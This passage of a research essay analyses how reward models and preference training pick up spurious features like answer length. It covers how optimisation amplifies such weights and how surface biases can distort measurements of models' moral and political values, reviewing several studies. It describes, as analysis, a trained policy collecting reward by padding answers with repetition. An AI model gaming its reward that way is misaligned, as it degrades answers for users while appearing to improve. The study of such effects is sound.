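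They prove that if μ_s or Σ_cs is not zero, then θ_s is "generically" not zero. In a footnote, they define "generically" to mean that exceptions exist but form a set of measure zero, so randomly chosen values of μ and Σ have zero probability of being an exception.

### Three cases

Take β = 1, Σ_cc = Σ_ss = 1 and Σ_cs = 0.5, so one unit is a typical difference between the two answers in a pair. Suppose annotators choose by the Bradley-Terry rule, with weights a = (a_c, a_s) on quality and length. If those weights are small, the same approximation gives μ = Σa/2.

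In case (a), annotators respond weakly to quality and not at all to length, with a = (0.4, 0). An answer one unit better wins 60% of the time. Then μ = (0.2, 0.1), and chosen answers are longer only because better answers tend to be longer. The weight on length is 2 × (0.1 − 0.5 × 0.2) / 0.75, which is zero.

In case (b), annotators also favour length a little, with a = (0.4, 0.1). This raises μ to (0.225, 0.15), and the model learns exactly the annotators' weight on length, 0.1.

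In case (c), annotators again care only about quality, but the model's measure of quality contains a random error with variance 1. The error is unrelated to the labels and to length, so μ and Σ_cs are the same as in case (a), while Σ_cc rises from 1 to 2. The terms therefore no longer cancel, and the model puts a weight of 0.17 on quality and 0.11 on length.

| | μ_c, μ_s | Mean bias | Leakage | Weight on length | Weight on quality |
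|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Quality alone | 0.2, 0.1 | +0.267 | −0.267 | 0 | 0.400 |
| (b) Annotators favour length | 0.225, 0.15 | +0.400 | −0.300 | 0.100 | 0.400 |
| (c) Quality measured with error | 0.2, 0.1 | +0.229 | −0.114 | 0.114 | 0.171 |

The model in case (c) makes good use of its information by treating length as a second clue to quality, which is more useful when the main measurement of quality is poor. If the error in that measurement has variance v, the weight on length is 0.2v / (0.75 + v) and the weight on measured quality is 0.3 / (0.75 + v). The two weights are equal at v = 1.5, and above that the model relies more on length than on measured quality.

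The formula can also give a feature weight when the labels show no skew towards it. Suppose answers with lists tend to be worse in other respects, so that Σ_cs is −0.5, and annotators give quality a weight of 0.4 and lists a weight of 0.2. The lower quality offsets the preference for lists, so lists are equally common among chosen and rejected answers, but the model still learns the 0.2 weight on lists. Something like this may explain why lists became more common in Eisenstein and colleagues' dialogue experiment even though the labels showed no skew towards them.

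### Faultless labels and unlimited data

According to a post that accompanies the paper, *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, training will put nonzero weight on spurious features even when the model's utility is linear in the features, the spurious features are imperfectly correlated with the causal ones, labels never favour the worse answer, data is unlimited, and the local regime holds.

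Case (a) is a counterexample except that its labels, though unbiased, are sometimes wrong. Length and quality are correlated, chosen answers are longer, the data are unlimited, and the weight on length is zero. This result does not depend on these particular numbers. Whenever labels follow the Bradley-Terry rule, μ equals Σa/2, so Σθ = 2μ/β gives θ = a/β, and a feature that annotators ignore gets no weight. The result also holds without the approximation, because logistic regression with unlimited data recovers the true weights when the labels follow a logistic rule and the model has all the relevant features.

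The claim still fails if the labels are faultless. If the better answer always wins and the differences are normally distributed, μ becomes (0.80, 0.40) and the two terms cancel again. The average value of β θ · Δφ at the approximate optimum would then be 1.27, which is well outside the local regime. Under the exact loss, the model can keep improving by raising its weight on quality, and putting weight on length does not help. With other distributions, the approximate formula can give length some weight, for example if slightly better answers are typically longer by the same amount as far better ones. That weight results from using a straight-line approximation where it no longer fits.

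The word "generically" is a problem because the theorem assumes that μ and Σ can vary independently. When labels depend only on quality, Σ largely determines μ, so the data fall into the set of exceptions that the theorem treats as negligible. This follows from the paper's own assumptions, which set the true weight of spurious features to zero.

The paper's appendix on linear models tests three ways of generating data. One has no annotator and draws feature differences from a normal distribution whose mean μ and covariance Σ can be chosen independently, so the theorem applies. In another, choices follow the Bradley-Terry rule with weight on both causal and spurious features, as in case (b) and the main linear experiments. In the third, choices depend on causal features alone, as in case (a). There the spurious weights overshot their predicted size and then drifted down, but they were still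 above it after 15,000 training steps.

Moya and colleagues attribute this gap to training having left the local regime, but unfinished training would produce the same pattern. The first step moves θ in the direction of μ, which includes the whole length lead, and only later steps subtract the part that quality explains. In case (a), gradient descent with small steps raises the weight on length to a peak of 0.077, when the weight on quality is 0.25, and then slowly returns it to zero. Stopping early therefore leaves some weight on length. Penalising large weights has a similar effect, because spreading a given prediction over two correlated features incurs a smaller penalty than putting it all on one. In case (a), a penalty equivalent to adding 0.5 to both variances leaves a weight of 0.05 on length and 0.25 on quality.

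The claim therefore holds when the labels reward the feature, when the model measures quality imperfectly, or when training stops short of the unpenalised optimum. Every real language model meets the second condition, since none measures the quality of an answer without error. Controlled experiments tend to meet it too. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) assumes that preferences depend only on core features, but in its hotel-recommendation task each hotel's quality includes a fixed noise term. Any spurious field that correlates with overall quality then carries information about a part of it that price, distance and star rating miss.

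A model can learn a length bias even from correct labels, and the remedy depends on the cause. A model that measures quality better will rely less on length in case (c), but in case (b) it will only learn the annotators' taste more accurately. The RM-Bench scores of the two Qwen-based Skywork models fit case (c), since the larger model lost less accuracy when style favoured the wrong answer. However, two models are weak evidence, and size may help in other ways.

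### Why more data from the same source does not help

Collecting more pairs is the usual cure for a badly estimated weight. To show why it fails here, Moya and colleagues compare two distributions of pairs, P for training and Q for deployment. Let J_Q(θ) be the average log-probability that a model with weights θ gives to the better answer in pairs from Q. Let θ_Q be the best weights for Q, θ_P the weights that unlimited training data from P would produce, and θ_n the weights learned from n pairs. The shortfall at deployment splits into two parts:

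J_Q(θ_Q) − J_Q(θ_n) = [J_Q(θ_Q) − J_Q(θ_P)] + [J_Q(θ_P) − J_Q(θ_n)].

The second bracket is the estimation error. Apart from a small contribution from any penalty on the weights, the bound on it shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so a hundred times as much data cuts it to about a tenth. The first bracket is the shift error, which does not depend on n because θ_P is the result of unlimited data.

If only the length statistics change between training and deployment, the objective changes by approximately

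(β/2) · θ_s · (μ_s in Q − μ_s in P).

Putting weight on length does no harm as long as length predicts quality the way it did in training. If that relationship weakens or reverses, the weight causes harm, and a larger weight causes more.

In case (c), if the differences are normally distributed, the model would score the truly better answer higher 75% of the time in any setting using its noisy measure of quality alone. With its learned weight on length, it does so 77% of the time while the correlation between length and quality holds, 72% when the correlation disappears, and 67% when it reverses. A developer who tests only on pairs like the training pairs will see the 77% and conclude that the weight on length is an improvement, which is true for those pairs.

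Moya and colleagues tested the prediction with a small neural network. Each simulated answer had a hidden quality, and a Bradley-Terry rule generated the labels from that quality alone. The network received ten causal features, ten spurious ones and one further shortcut feature, all scrambled together by a fixed random network so that the input did not show which was which. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* reports that on test pairs with the spurious correlations reversed, the network's accuracy stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

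Random guessing would score 50%, so the network was following the reversed features. If the test labels contained the same randomness as the training labels, a network that tracked quality perfectly would score about 73%, and one that tracked the opposite of quality would score about 27%. In that case, the network relied almost completely on spurious features.

The settings in the appendix explain why. Each causal feature equals the hidden quality plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. The shortcut equals 6 times the quality plus noise with a standard deviation of only 0.15. Even the average of all ten causal features is about 13 times as noisy as the shortcut once both are on the same scale. This is an extreme form of case (c), because the supposedly spurious feature is by far the best available measure of quality, and more data only confirms that. The experiment is good evidence that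 extra data from the same source cannot undo reliance on the shortcut, but it does not show that a network with a clean measure of quality would come to rely on it.

A linear version of the experiment is harder to explain. The labels depended on causal features alone, and the correlation with the spurious features was 0.75. With up to 50,000 training pairs, accuracy under reversal levelled off just below chance, although an exact fit would have given the spurious features no weight. The team capped the overall size of the weights, which spreads weight in the same way as a penalty, but with unit variances a cap alone could not push accuracy below 50%. Some other detail of the set-up must have contributed.

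Data from a different source can help if length and quality are related differently in that data. Tie training, which Moya and colleagues propose as a remedy, also works by changing the distribution of pairs.

### How optimisation enlarges a small weight

If length has a weight of 0.1 and one of two equally good answers is a unit longer, the Bradley-Terry rule gives the longer one only a 52.5% chance of being preferred. But a procedure that always keeps the highest-scoring answer will keep the longer one every time. Moya and colleagues make this point about greedy policies, which always choose the answer with the highest reward. A small spurious weight can flip the decision whenever the candidates are otherwise close. The same is true of best-of-n, and close candidates are common when one model writes all of them.

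Training a policy also magnifies the weight on length, because the optimal policy depends on the reward divided by β. At β = 0.1, a reward weight of 0.1 becomes a policy weight of 1. DPO also scales the weight by 1/β, because its optimum is Σθ = 2μ/β. However, the weight on quality grows by the same factor, so β alone does not explain why length would dominate.

Length is also easier to change than quality, because the reference model's answers usually vary more in length. Suppose a reward model has the weights from case (b), 0.4 on quality and 0.1 on length. Let the length and quality of the reference model's answers to a prompt be independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 for length and 0.3 for quality. Optimising at β = 0.1 shifts each feature's average by its variance times its weight, divided by β. Average length rises by 1 unit and average quality by 0.36,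 so length increases almost three times as much even though quality has four times the weight.

Optimisation can also break the correlation between length and quality that gave length its weight. In the training pairs, longer answers may have been better because their writers had more to say. The policy gets the same reward for length whether it adds content or repetition, and repetition is easier to produce. As the policy pads its answers more, length stops predicting quality. The policy's output becomes the new distribution Q, and the shift error grows even if users ask the same things.

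## How a surface bias could distort a measurement of values

A small weight on length can make a model's answers much longer. It could also change what the model says about right and wrong, if five claims hold:

1. Preference labels on moral questions correlate with a surface feature, such as length.
2. Training puts weight on that feature.
3. Answers that take one moral position have more of the feature than answers that take the opposite one.
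4. Training therefore makes the model state that position more often.
5. The change is not evidence about the model's values.

Each claim faces a serious objection. A measurement can also be wrong even when the model's position has not changed, either because the researcher mistakes the model's style for its values or because the measuring instrument is itself biased.

### From biased labels to a different verdict

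The best evidence that labels on moral questions track length comes from Chen and colleagues, who found a larger reward for length on controversial topics. The longer answers may really have covered more viewpoints, as people perceived them to. Lamparth and colleagues point out that more comparisons can't settle the matter, because many different reward functions fit the same preferences. But the correlation alone is enough for the argument. Even if length usually signals quality, a reward for length will favor the longer of two equally good moral answers.

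The correlation may also be slight. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines data in which chosen answers average 956 characters and rejected ones 940. A small gap can still matter, since a 5% gap was enough for Park and colleagues' model to double the length of its answers.

Training won't necessarily make a model rely on length if the model can measure quality well, but models seem to favour surface explanations when deeper ones fit the data too. In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) showed nine models the past choices of an imaginary user. For example, the user might always prefer a formal AI agent that avoids harm to an informal one that pursues justice. The models then had to predict whether the user would choose an informal agent that avoids harm or a formal one that pursues justice. They predicted the choice that matched the value only 30%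 of the time. They did better when told to follow the value, but still stayed below 50%.

Those models learned from examples in a prompt, without any training, and the examples fitted both explanations equally well. A stronger objection is that recent reward models gave padded answers lower scores in tests by Fein and colleagues, so length may be the wrong feature to worry about in current systems. Confident tone is a better candidate because it had larger effects on the same reward models.

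The claim that moral positions differ in their surface features is the easiest to doubt. A good writer can condemn or permit at any length, though condemnation might run longer because it includes reasons and advice. *EVALUESTEER* (2025), a test of whether reward models can adapt to different users, treats length, confidence and tone as separate from values. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) also offer evidence against the claim in *Consistency Is Not Validity*. They trained a small model to argue moral dilemmas under five ethical frameworks, with the model itself judging which arguments were better. Words such as "must" and "should" became much more common, and 86% of the style features they tracked moved in the same direction under every framework. If a reward for style affects all frameworks alike, it doesn't give any of them an advantage.

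However, the prompts assigned the frameworks, so the model could not earn reward by switching frameworks. And features sometimes do differ between positions. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes a reward model trained on a control set whose preferred answers averaged 6.05 hedging words, against 4.43 in the rejected ones. The reward model still preferred harmful answers in 9.5% of test cases, possibly because the harmful answers in the test hedged more.

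### A worked example of a changed verdict

Invented numbers show how far a position could move. A user asks whether it was wrong to tell a friend a comforting lie. The reference model condemns the lie in half of its answers and permits it in the other half. The answers are equally good, but the condemning ones are 30 tokens longer, and the reward model adds 0.002 points per token. Condemning answers therefore score 0.06 points higher. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of condemning by

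exp(0.06 / 0.05) = exp(1.2) ≈ 3.3,

and the share of condemning answers rises from 50% to about 77%.

This bias would be hard to notice in the labels. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, a lead of 0.06 points gives the condemning answer a 51.5% chance of being preferred, and it would take about 4,400 comparisons to distinguish that from chance at the usual confidence level.

The effect is largest where the model's verdicts were close to evenly split before training. If it had condemned the lie 5% of the time, training would raise that to 15%, and its most common verdict would stay the same. But a researcher who records only the most common verdict would see that verdict flip on every dilemma where the model had condemned the act between 23% and 50% of the time.

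One might object that the policy could collect the reward by writing longer answers of both kinds. The optimal policy does that too. Let w be the reward per token, and suppose that the lengths of condemning and permitting answers are normally distributed with standard deviations σ_c and σ_p. The log-odds of condemning then change by

(w/β) · (difference in average length) + ½ (w/β)² · (σ_c² − σ_p²).

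If both standard deviations are 50 tokens, the last term is zero. Both kinds of answer grow by 100 tokens, and the condemning share still reaches 77%. If permitting answers vary more in length, with a standard deviation of 65 tokens, the condemning share falls to 46%, because the longest answers the model can easily write are now permitting ones. Average lengths alone are therefore not enough to predict which way a position will move.

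The most damaging objection comes from *Value Drifts* (2025), which tracked models' stances on topics such as immigration and climate change through training and found that preference optimisation changed them very little. The large shifts came earlier, when the models were learning to imitate example answers. Small average changes could hide large ones on a few finely balanced dilemmas, but the result still counts against surface bias in preference data as a general explanation of models' moral outlooks.

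### Style counted as values

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two models agree on every verdict and on how much each consideration matters. Model A makes two points per answer, while model B writes three times as much and makes six. Each point has a 30% chance of invoking fairness and a 10% chance of invoking loyalty, independently of the others. A researcher counts how many answers mention each value at least once.

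| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that mention fairness | 51% | 88% |
| Answers that mention loyalty | 19% | 47% |
| Ratio of fairness to loyalty | 2.7 | 1.9 |

Model B wrongly appears to care more about both values and to give loyalty more weight relative to fairness. Counting mentions per point would solve the problem here, but only because the points are independent. A model that avoids repetition will add new values more slowly as its answer grows, so dividing by length would make the wordier model look less concerned with values than it is.

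*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) used an instrument of this general kind to extract 3,307 values that Claude models stated or demonstrated in hundreds of thousands of conversations. A surface bias doesn't make such a catalogue less accurate as a description of what the replies express, but it could mislead someone who compares two models' catalogues and infers that the model with more entries has richer values.

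The amount a model writes can also change how its values rank. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, asked models to present arguments about everyday dilemmas in order of preference, and ranked values by how early they appeared. Rankings based on five arguments agreed less with those based on ten or twenty than the ten- and twenty-argument rankings agreed with each other. They also correlated only weakly with rankings inferred from the same models' short decisions, though decisions and ordered arguments differ in more than length.

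Tone can distort a measurement in the same way. After De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained their model, the share of its replies to people seeking advice that were indirect and hedged fell from 25.5% to 6.2%. But when the model was given a conflict as told by each side, the rate at which it sided with the person telling the story barely changed, from 45.3% to 44.0%. Anyone using tone to measure moral conviction would have recorded a large change in the model's character.

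### A biased instrument

Researchers sometimes use a reward model to measure values, and its bias then directly affects the result. If the reward model from the example about the comforting lie has learned nothing about lying, it still scores the condemning answer 0.06 points higher because that answer is 30 tokens longer. A researcher who compares the scores will therefore record a condemnation every time. The same bias that produced a 51.5% preference in the labels and a 77% share in the trained policy now produces 100%. Cutting 40 tokens from the condemning answer would reverse the finding.

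Surface features can't explain everything that reward models appear to value. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) ranked one-word answers by score, so length and layout could hardly affect the ranking. Reward models built on Gemma and on Llama, two families of open language models, still differed in the values they favoured.

A language model used as a judge can also introduce bias, but how much probably depends on what it has to decide. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) let models answer moral dilemmas in free text and asked two judge models from different families only to transcribe the decisions. The judges agreed on 99.3% of the answers and never recorded opposite decisions. Length and tone have more room to bias a judge that must decide which answer shows greater moral concern.

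### Values with an accidental origin

There is a strong philosophical objection to the assumption, made in the argument above, that a position acquired through a length bias isn't really one of the model's values. People often acquire values by accident. Someone may care about honesty because the honest children at school were popular, and few people would call the adult's honesty an illusion for that reason. If a trained model condemns comforting lies in long and short answers, in advice and in fiction, and avoids telling them itself, it seems to value honesty regardless of how it came to do so.

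Dispositionalism, a widely held theory of mental states, supports the objection. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains that, on this theory, to desire something is to have suitable dispositions across a range of actual and possible circumstances. This definition includes no condition on how the dispositions arose. A stronger form of the objection is that every disposition a model gets from preference training comes from rewards for features that merely accompany what people wanted, so if that kind of origin disqualified a value, preference training could never instil one.

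The objection succeeds against the claim as stated above, because a position with an accidental origin can still be a value. But the objection assumes that the position holds across situations, and a position that depends on length does not. Zare (2026) similarly argues in *Functional Emotion Without Character* that alignment requires more than approved outputs. It also requires evidence that the dispositions behind them remain stable under perturbation and changing incentives. The useful test is therefore whether the model still takes the position when the surface feature no longer accompanies it.

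In the comforting lie example, a researcher could fix the lengths of the two possible answers and see how often the model condemns the lie. The table shows what three policies would do, using the same invented numbers. One has learned only to prefer longer answers, another has learned to condemn such lies, and the third has learned some of both.

| | Condemning answer 30 tokens longer | Equal lengths | Condemning answer 30 tokens shorter |
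|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers length | 77% | 50% | 23% |
| Condemns the lie | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| Equal parts of both | 77% | 65% | 50% |

The two policies are indistinguishable under the conditions in which they were trained, but they behave differently when length no longer predicts the verdict. Unlike the policy that follows length, the policy that condemns the lie at any length has a disposition worth calling a value, even if a length bias produced it.

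Ashkinaze and colleagues borrow from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt the idea that deep values are desires people want to have, rather than things they simply want. This suggests a stricter standard, under which even a stable disposition might be only a habit. The standard is hard to apply to language models, though, because a model's endorsement of its own values is another stated position and could reflect the same biases.

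The counterfactual test has limits. Shortening an answer can change its position, as in the example about the sister's husband. The test also rules out only the features that the researcher varied, so a verdict that stays the same when length changes may still depend on confident tone. Even a verdict that doesn't depend on style may change with the situation. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that changing the context in which a model is deployed shifted its preferences far more than paraphrasing the question or reordering the options did.

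Such a shift counts against a value only if the changed detail is morally irrelevant. An honest person, for example, may speak differently at a funeral and in court. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) adds details to a case, checks that they don't change its moral content, and then tests whether the model still identifies the same morally relevant features. Complete invariance is too strict a standard, because people's moral judgments also vary somewhat with wording.

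### Reliability and validity

Psychologists and economists have long measured things they can't observe directly, and their terms help describe these failures. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result. It has construct validity if it measures the intended quantity, called the construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two kinds of evidence for construct validity. Convergent validity means that different measures of the same construct agree. Discriminant validity means that these measures agree with each other more than with measures of other constructs.

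A reliable measurement can still reflect a surface bias, because a model that always prefers longer answers is perfectly consistent. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) reports a case of consistency without validity, in which models advised a household on whether to vote for cleaner rivers at a given yearly tax. Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended voting yes in all 600 of its first trials, at taxes from $20 to $3,000. When asked for the highest tax worth paying, it gave median answers ranging from $575 to $1,650, even though the household in that version was richer.

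Consistent answers to a questionnaire can also come from a surface bias rather than the trait being measured. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave personality and risk questionnaires to 56 models. Where agreeing with nearly every item indicated the same trait, the models' answers were highly consistent, with reliability coefficients of 0.85 to 0.96. When half the items were reversed, the consistency almost disappeared, because the models had mostly been favouring one end of the scale.

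Reversed items help separate a model's trait from its response bias. On a scale from 1 to 5, suppose a model averages 4.2 on items such as "I worry about things" and 3.8 on reversed items such as "I keep my cool". Half the difference, 0.2, is its lean towards worry. The two scores average 4, and the one-point excess over the midpoint of 3 is response bias. The ordinary items alone would have made the model look anxious. Meyer and colleagues doubt that preference training causes this bias, since some models lean towards the high end of the scale and others towards the low end. Their result shows that a stable response bias can be mistaken for a trait, whatever causes the bias.

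Training can improve reliability while validity gets worse. In the experiment by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues, the model's verdict changed with the order of the options on 14.3% of ambiguous dilemmas before training and 6.6% after. But its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

Agreement between different measures is more useful evidence, provided that they don't share the same bias. Two counts of values in long answers will agree if length drives both. Huang compared formats with less in common, and found that positions inferred from numerical ratings correlated with those transcribed from free text at a median of 0.87. A number has almost no style, so length or tone is unlikely to explain that agreement. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) found weaker agreement for altruism, which it measured in 24 models through word associations,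 forced choices and self-descriptions. The correlations between these measures ranged from 0.22 to 0.36, and none was statistically significant, though with so few models the study could have missed a moderate relationship.

Discriminant validity is the most direct check for a surface bias. A fairness score, for example, should not track the length of a model's answers. It does in the example of the two models with identical views, which differ only in how much they write. With real models, a correlation between value scores and length would be a warning but not proof, since models that write more may also hold different views. To test whether length itself affects the score, a researcher would have to vary the length of one model's answers and see whether its score changes.

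## What reward models prefer on moral questions

A language model may refuse a moral question or answer it differently each time, but a reward model scores any text, so several research groups have studied values through scores instead of answers. In these scores, a difference in length can look like a difference in values. If a reward model adds w points per token, and the texts for one position are on average d tokens longer, length adds w × d points to that position's lead. Length therefore distorts the measurement only if the reward model gives it weight and the two sets of texts differ in length. Most researchers have left the reward model unchanged and instead matched the texts' style, varied style and value independently, adjusted for length afterwards, or cut the answers to one word.

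### Political statements matched in style

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on the same topic, and told it to keep the two as similar as possible in style and length. In one pair, the left-leaning statement calls for more regulation of business to protect consumers and the environment, and the right-leaning one calls for less, to promote innovation and growth. Both have ten words and almost the same grammar. Other pairs are less closely matched. In one on clean energy, the left-leaning statement has 15 words about new jobs and a sustainable future, while the right-leaning one has 12 about distorted markets and wasted taxes. A reward model that prefers longer or more cheerful sentences would pick the left-leaning statement,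 regardless of what it had learned about energy.

Three public reward models trained on ordinary human preferences all gave left-leaning statements higher average scores than right-leaning ones. The larger models showed a stronger lean, but their training data also differed.

To test whether subjective preferences caused the preference for left-leaning statements, the team trained reward models on right and wrong answers instead. They trained three sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, on each of four datasets: science questions, claims about Wikipedia subjects, questions designed to elicit falsehoods, and simple facts and falsehoods written by language models. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements still scored higher on average. Political content in the training data is unlikely to be the cause, because a keyword search found it in about 2% of one dataset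 and less than 1% of the others, and the team removed it before training.

That left style. If "not" is more common in false statements than in true ones, and also more common in right-leaning statements than in left-leaning ones, a reward model that has learned to mark down "not" will appear to lean left. To look for such accidents, Fulay and colleagues fitted a simple word-counting model, known as an n-gram baseline, to each dataset. It counts how often each word, and each run of two or three words, occurs in true and in false statements. It then scores a new statement by adding up

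log [P(phrase | true) / P(phrase | false)]

over the phrases in it. Such a model can use only wording, so if it leaned the same way as the neural reward models, wording could explain their lean as well. This happened with the generated facts. With the other three datasets, the baseline's results had no clear relationship to the direction or size of the neural models' lean, and the team concluded that style does not explain most of the bias.

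The baseline detects telltale words well but other kinds of style poorly. It compares the proportions of phrases within true and false statements, so it would not detect a tendency for true statements to be longer. It also misses any tone that depends on a whole sentence. Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out a systematic difference in style between the left-leaning and right-leaning statements.

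The breakdown by topic is better evidence against a simple stylistic explanation. In a regression on the three public models' scores, left-leaning statements score about 1.4 points higher on climate change, but right-leaning ones score about 0.1 points higher on taxation. A general preference for longer or more positive sentences would favour the same side on every topic, unless the style of the pairs also varied by topic.

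A different way of using the scores produces a less clearly left-leaning picture. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, took 493 questions from American opinion surveys and scored every answer option with seven reward models, two of which Fulay and colleagues had also tested. For each question, Elle converted the scores into shares,

share of an option = exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over all options,

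and compared the shares with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The reward models matched Southerners and people with less formal education best, and people with more extreme political ideologies worse. The ranking of groups was similar across reward models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. How closely a reward model matched people overall depended mainly on which reward model it was.

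Survey options are short, so length can have little effect, but converting scores into shares can mislead. Two options with scores of 1 and 0 get shares of 73% and 27%. A second reward model might rank every option the same way on a scale ten times as wide, which would make the shares almost 100% and 0%. The first model would better match a group whose members disagree, and the second a group whose members agree, even though both models rank the options identically. Some of the differences that Elle found between reward models may therefore be differences of scale. Likewise, if most of the reward models produce fairly even shares, groups whose members disagree will rank high with all of those models.

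### Values and styles varied independently

Two texts may differ in style even when their writer was told to keep them similar. *EVALUESTEER* solves this problem by presenting each position in contrasting styles. The team took 24 statements from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs, and matched each with a question that a real user had asked a chatbot. GPT-4o wrote one answer in line with the statement and one less in line with it. The team then had the answers rewritten to be verbose or concise, hard or easy to read, confident or hesitant, and warm or cold. The verbose versions average 218 words and the concise ones 49.

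Each question yields six kinds of pair. In four of them, the answers express different values. Two of these four use the same style for both answers, one kind for each style, and the other two use different styles, one kind for each way of assigning the styles to the values. In the remaining two kinds, the answers express the same value in different styles.

Comparing a secular and a traditional answer in every combination of verbose and concise styles separates value from style. Suppose a reward model adds 1 point for a verbose answer and 0.2 points for a secular one. The secular answer wins by 0.2 in the two comparisons where the styles match, wins by 1.2 when only it is verbose, and loses by 0.8 when only the traditional answer is verbose. It wins three of the four comparisons, and its average lead is 0.2, which equals the weight on secular content. Without that weight, the average lead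 would be zero however strongly the reward model preferred verbose answers.

The team tested two reward models from Skywork and four language models acting as judges. With no information about the user, all six favoured secular answers, such as those that treat God as unimportant or express little national pride. They disagreed about abortion, homosexuality and trust in other people. Their preferences were weaker and less consistent on the survey's second scale, which runs from survival values, such as economic security, to self-expression. They favoured answers that put quality of life above economic security, but also answers that express low life satisfaction, which the scale counts as a survival value.

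The four styles can't explain the secular lean, because each appears equally often on both sides, but other differences between the answers might. The answer less in line with a statement doesn't always oppose it, and on abortion it may only be more neutral. A system that prefers balanced answers would then appear to favour whichever position the balanced answer represented. GPT-4o may also write better arguments for some positions than for others.

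On the same pairs, five of the six systems preferred verbose answers, while Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred concise ones. Answers that were cold or hard to read also tended to do better. The evidence on confidence is less consistent. The paper's detailed results single out GPT-4.1 Mini as preferring confident answers, but its discussion attributes this preference to five of the six systems. Both Skywork reward models preferred verbose answers, although Skywork models lost accuracy when Fein and colleagues padded correct arithmetic, so extra words evidently have a different effect in discussions of values.

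In another test, the systems read a profile of a user's values and preferred styles, then chose between an answer that matched only the values and one that matched only the style. The instructions did not rank one above the other. On average, the systems favored the style match by 33 percentage points, or roughly 66% to 34%. The margin was largest for Skywork's Qwen-based reward model, at 47 points, or about 73% to 27%.

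The systems still favoured style over values when the team cut the profile from about 200 statements about values and four about style to four of each. Difficulty finding the relevant value in a long profile is therefore unlikely to be the only reason style won. The systems could also recognise the values. Given only the relevant parts of the profile, the best of them chose correctly more than 99% of the time. That figure is partly due to selection, because the team had kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged correctly under the same conditions.

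This test measures how well the systems follow a described user, not how strongly style and value affect their scores when no user is described. The 33-point margin is therefore not an estimate of how much style distorts a measured value.

### Adjusting for length and rewording the question

Rewriting every item in existing moral test sets in several styles would take a lot of work. It is easier to estimate statistically how much length contributed to the result. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, did this with ETHICS, an established collection of moral test items. Its utilitarianism items pair two short scenarios, one more pleasant than the other for the person involved. The reward model scores each scenario as a reply to the question "Is the following situation pleasant for the person?" and is correct if it gives the more pleasant scenario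 the higher score.

Five reward models that they studied in depth did little better than guessing, with accuracies from 0.417 to 0.585. To find out whether length was responsible, Ghazaryan and Dönmez fitted

log-odds of a correct choice = β₀ + β₁ · (length of the more pleasant scenario − length of the other),

with length in tokens. The slope β₁ shows how strongly the reward model favours length, and β₀ gives its accuracy on pairs of equal length. The slopes ranged from 0.07 to 0.14. A reward model that was otherwise guessing would therefore choose a scenario ten tokens longer between 67% and 80% of the time.

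Yet accuracy at equal length was within 0.03 of the raw accuracy for all five. The two kinds of scenario average 14.4 and 14.7 words, so extra length helps the wrong answer about as often as the right one. In the terms used above, w is substantial but d is close to zero, so length determines many individual comparisons but has little effect on overall accuracy.

The wording of the question mattered far more. Ghazaryan and Dönmez replaced the yes-or-no question with a request to describe a situation a person would find pleasant. They made a similar change to the commonsense items, which contrast acceptable and unacceptable actions. The table gives the accuracies.

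| Reward model | Utilitarianism, original question | Same, at equal length | Utilitarianism, reworded | Commonsense, original question | Commonsense, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 8B | 0.497 | 0.505 | 0.698 | 0.568 | 0.976 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 0.585 | 0.597 | 0.731 | 0.540 | 0.959 |
| INF-ORM 70B | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.693 | 0.394 | 0.996 |
| InternLM2 7B | 0.544 | 0.565 | 0.768 | 0.893 | 0.973 |
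| Eurus 7B | 0.506 | 0.524 | 0.787 | 0.675 | 0.974 |

On the utilitarianism items, adjusting for length changed accuracy by at most 2 points, while rewording the question changed it by 15 to 28 points. With the new wording, INF-ORM, the largest of the five reward models, switched from preferring the less pleasant scenario to preferring the more pleasant one. On the commonsense items, it went from choosing the unacceptable action 61% of the time to almost never choosing it. This is likely because a story is a strange reply to a yes-or-no question, so the original scores had little to do with the story's moral content.

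The commonsense results also depended on how the researchers formed the pairs. They first paired neighbouring items with opposite labels, which joined unrelated texts in 806 of 1,560 cases. The table shows only matched pairs, in which two short descriptions are nearly identical except for the detail that makes one action wrong. The near-perfect scores don't extend to long Reddit posts, where an acceptable post outscored an unacceptable one only 58% to 66% of the time, even with the reworded prompt.

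Rewording can change a reward model's preferences even when the texts being compared are the same length. One test of gender bias uses pairs of sentences that differ only in a pronoun and have the same number of tokens. The Skywork model scored the female version higher in 27% of pairs, and in 39% after the researchers added an instruction to complete the sentence. Some of the variation on this test is numerical noise, since changing the batch size changed between 2% and 20% of decisions on identical sentences, depending on the reward model.

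Length could still distort other measurements, despite the utilitarianism result. With the same slopes, a measurement would be badly distorted if the answers for one position were regularly ten tokens longer. Open-ended answers to moral questions can easily differ by more than that.

### One-word answers

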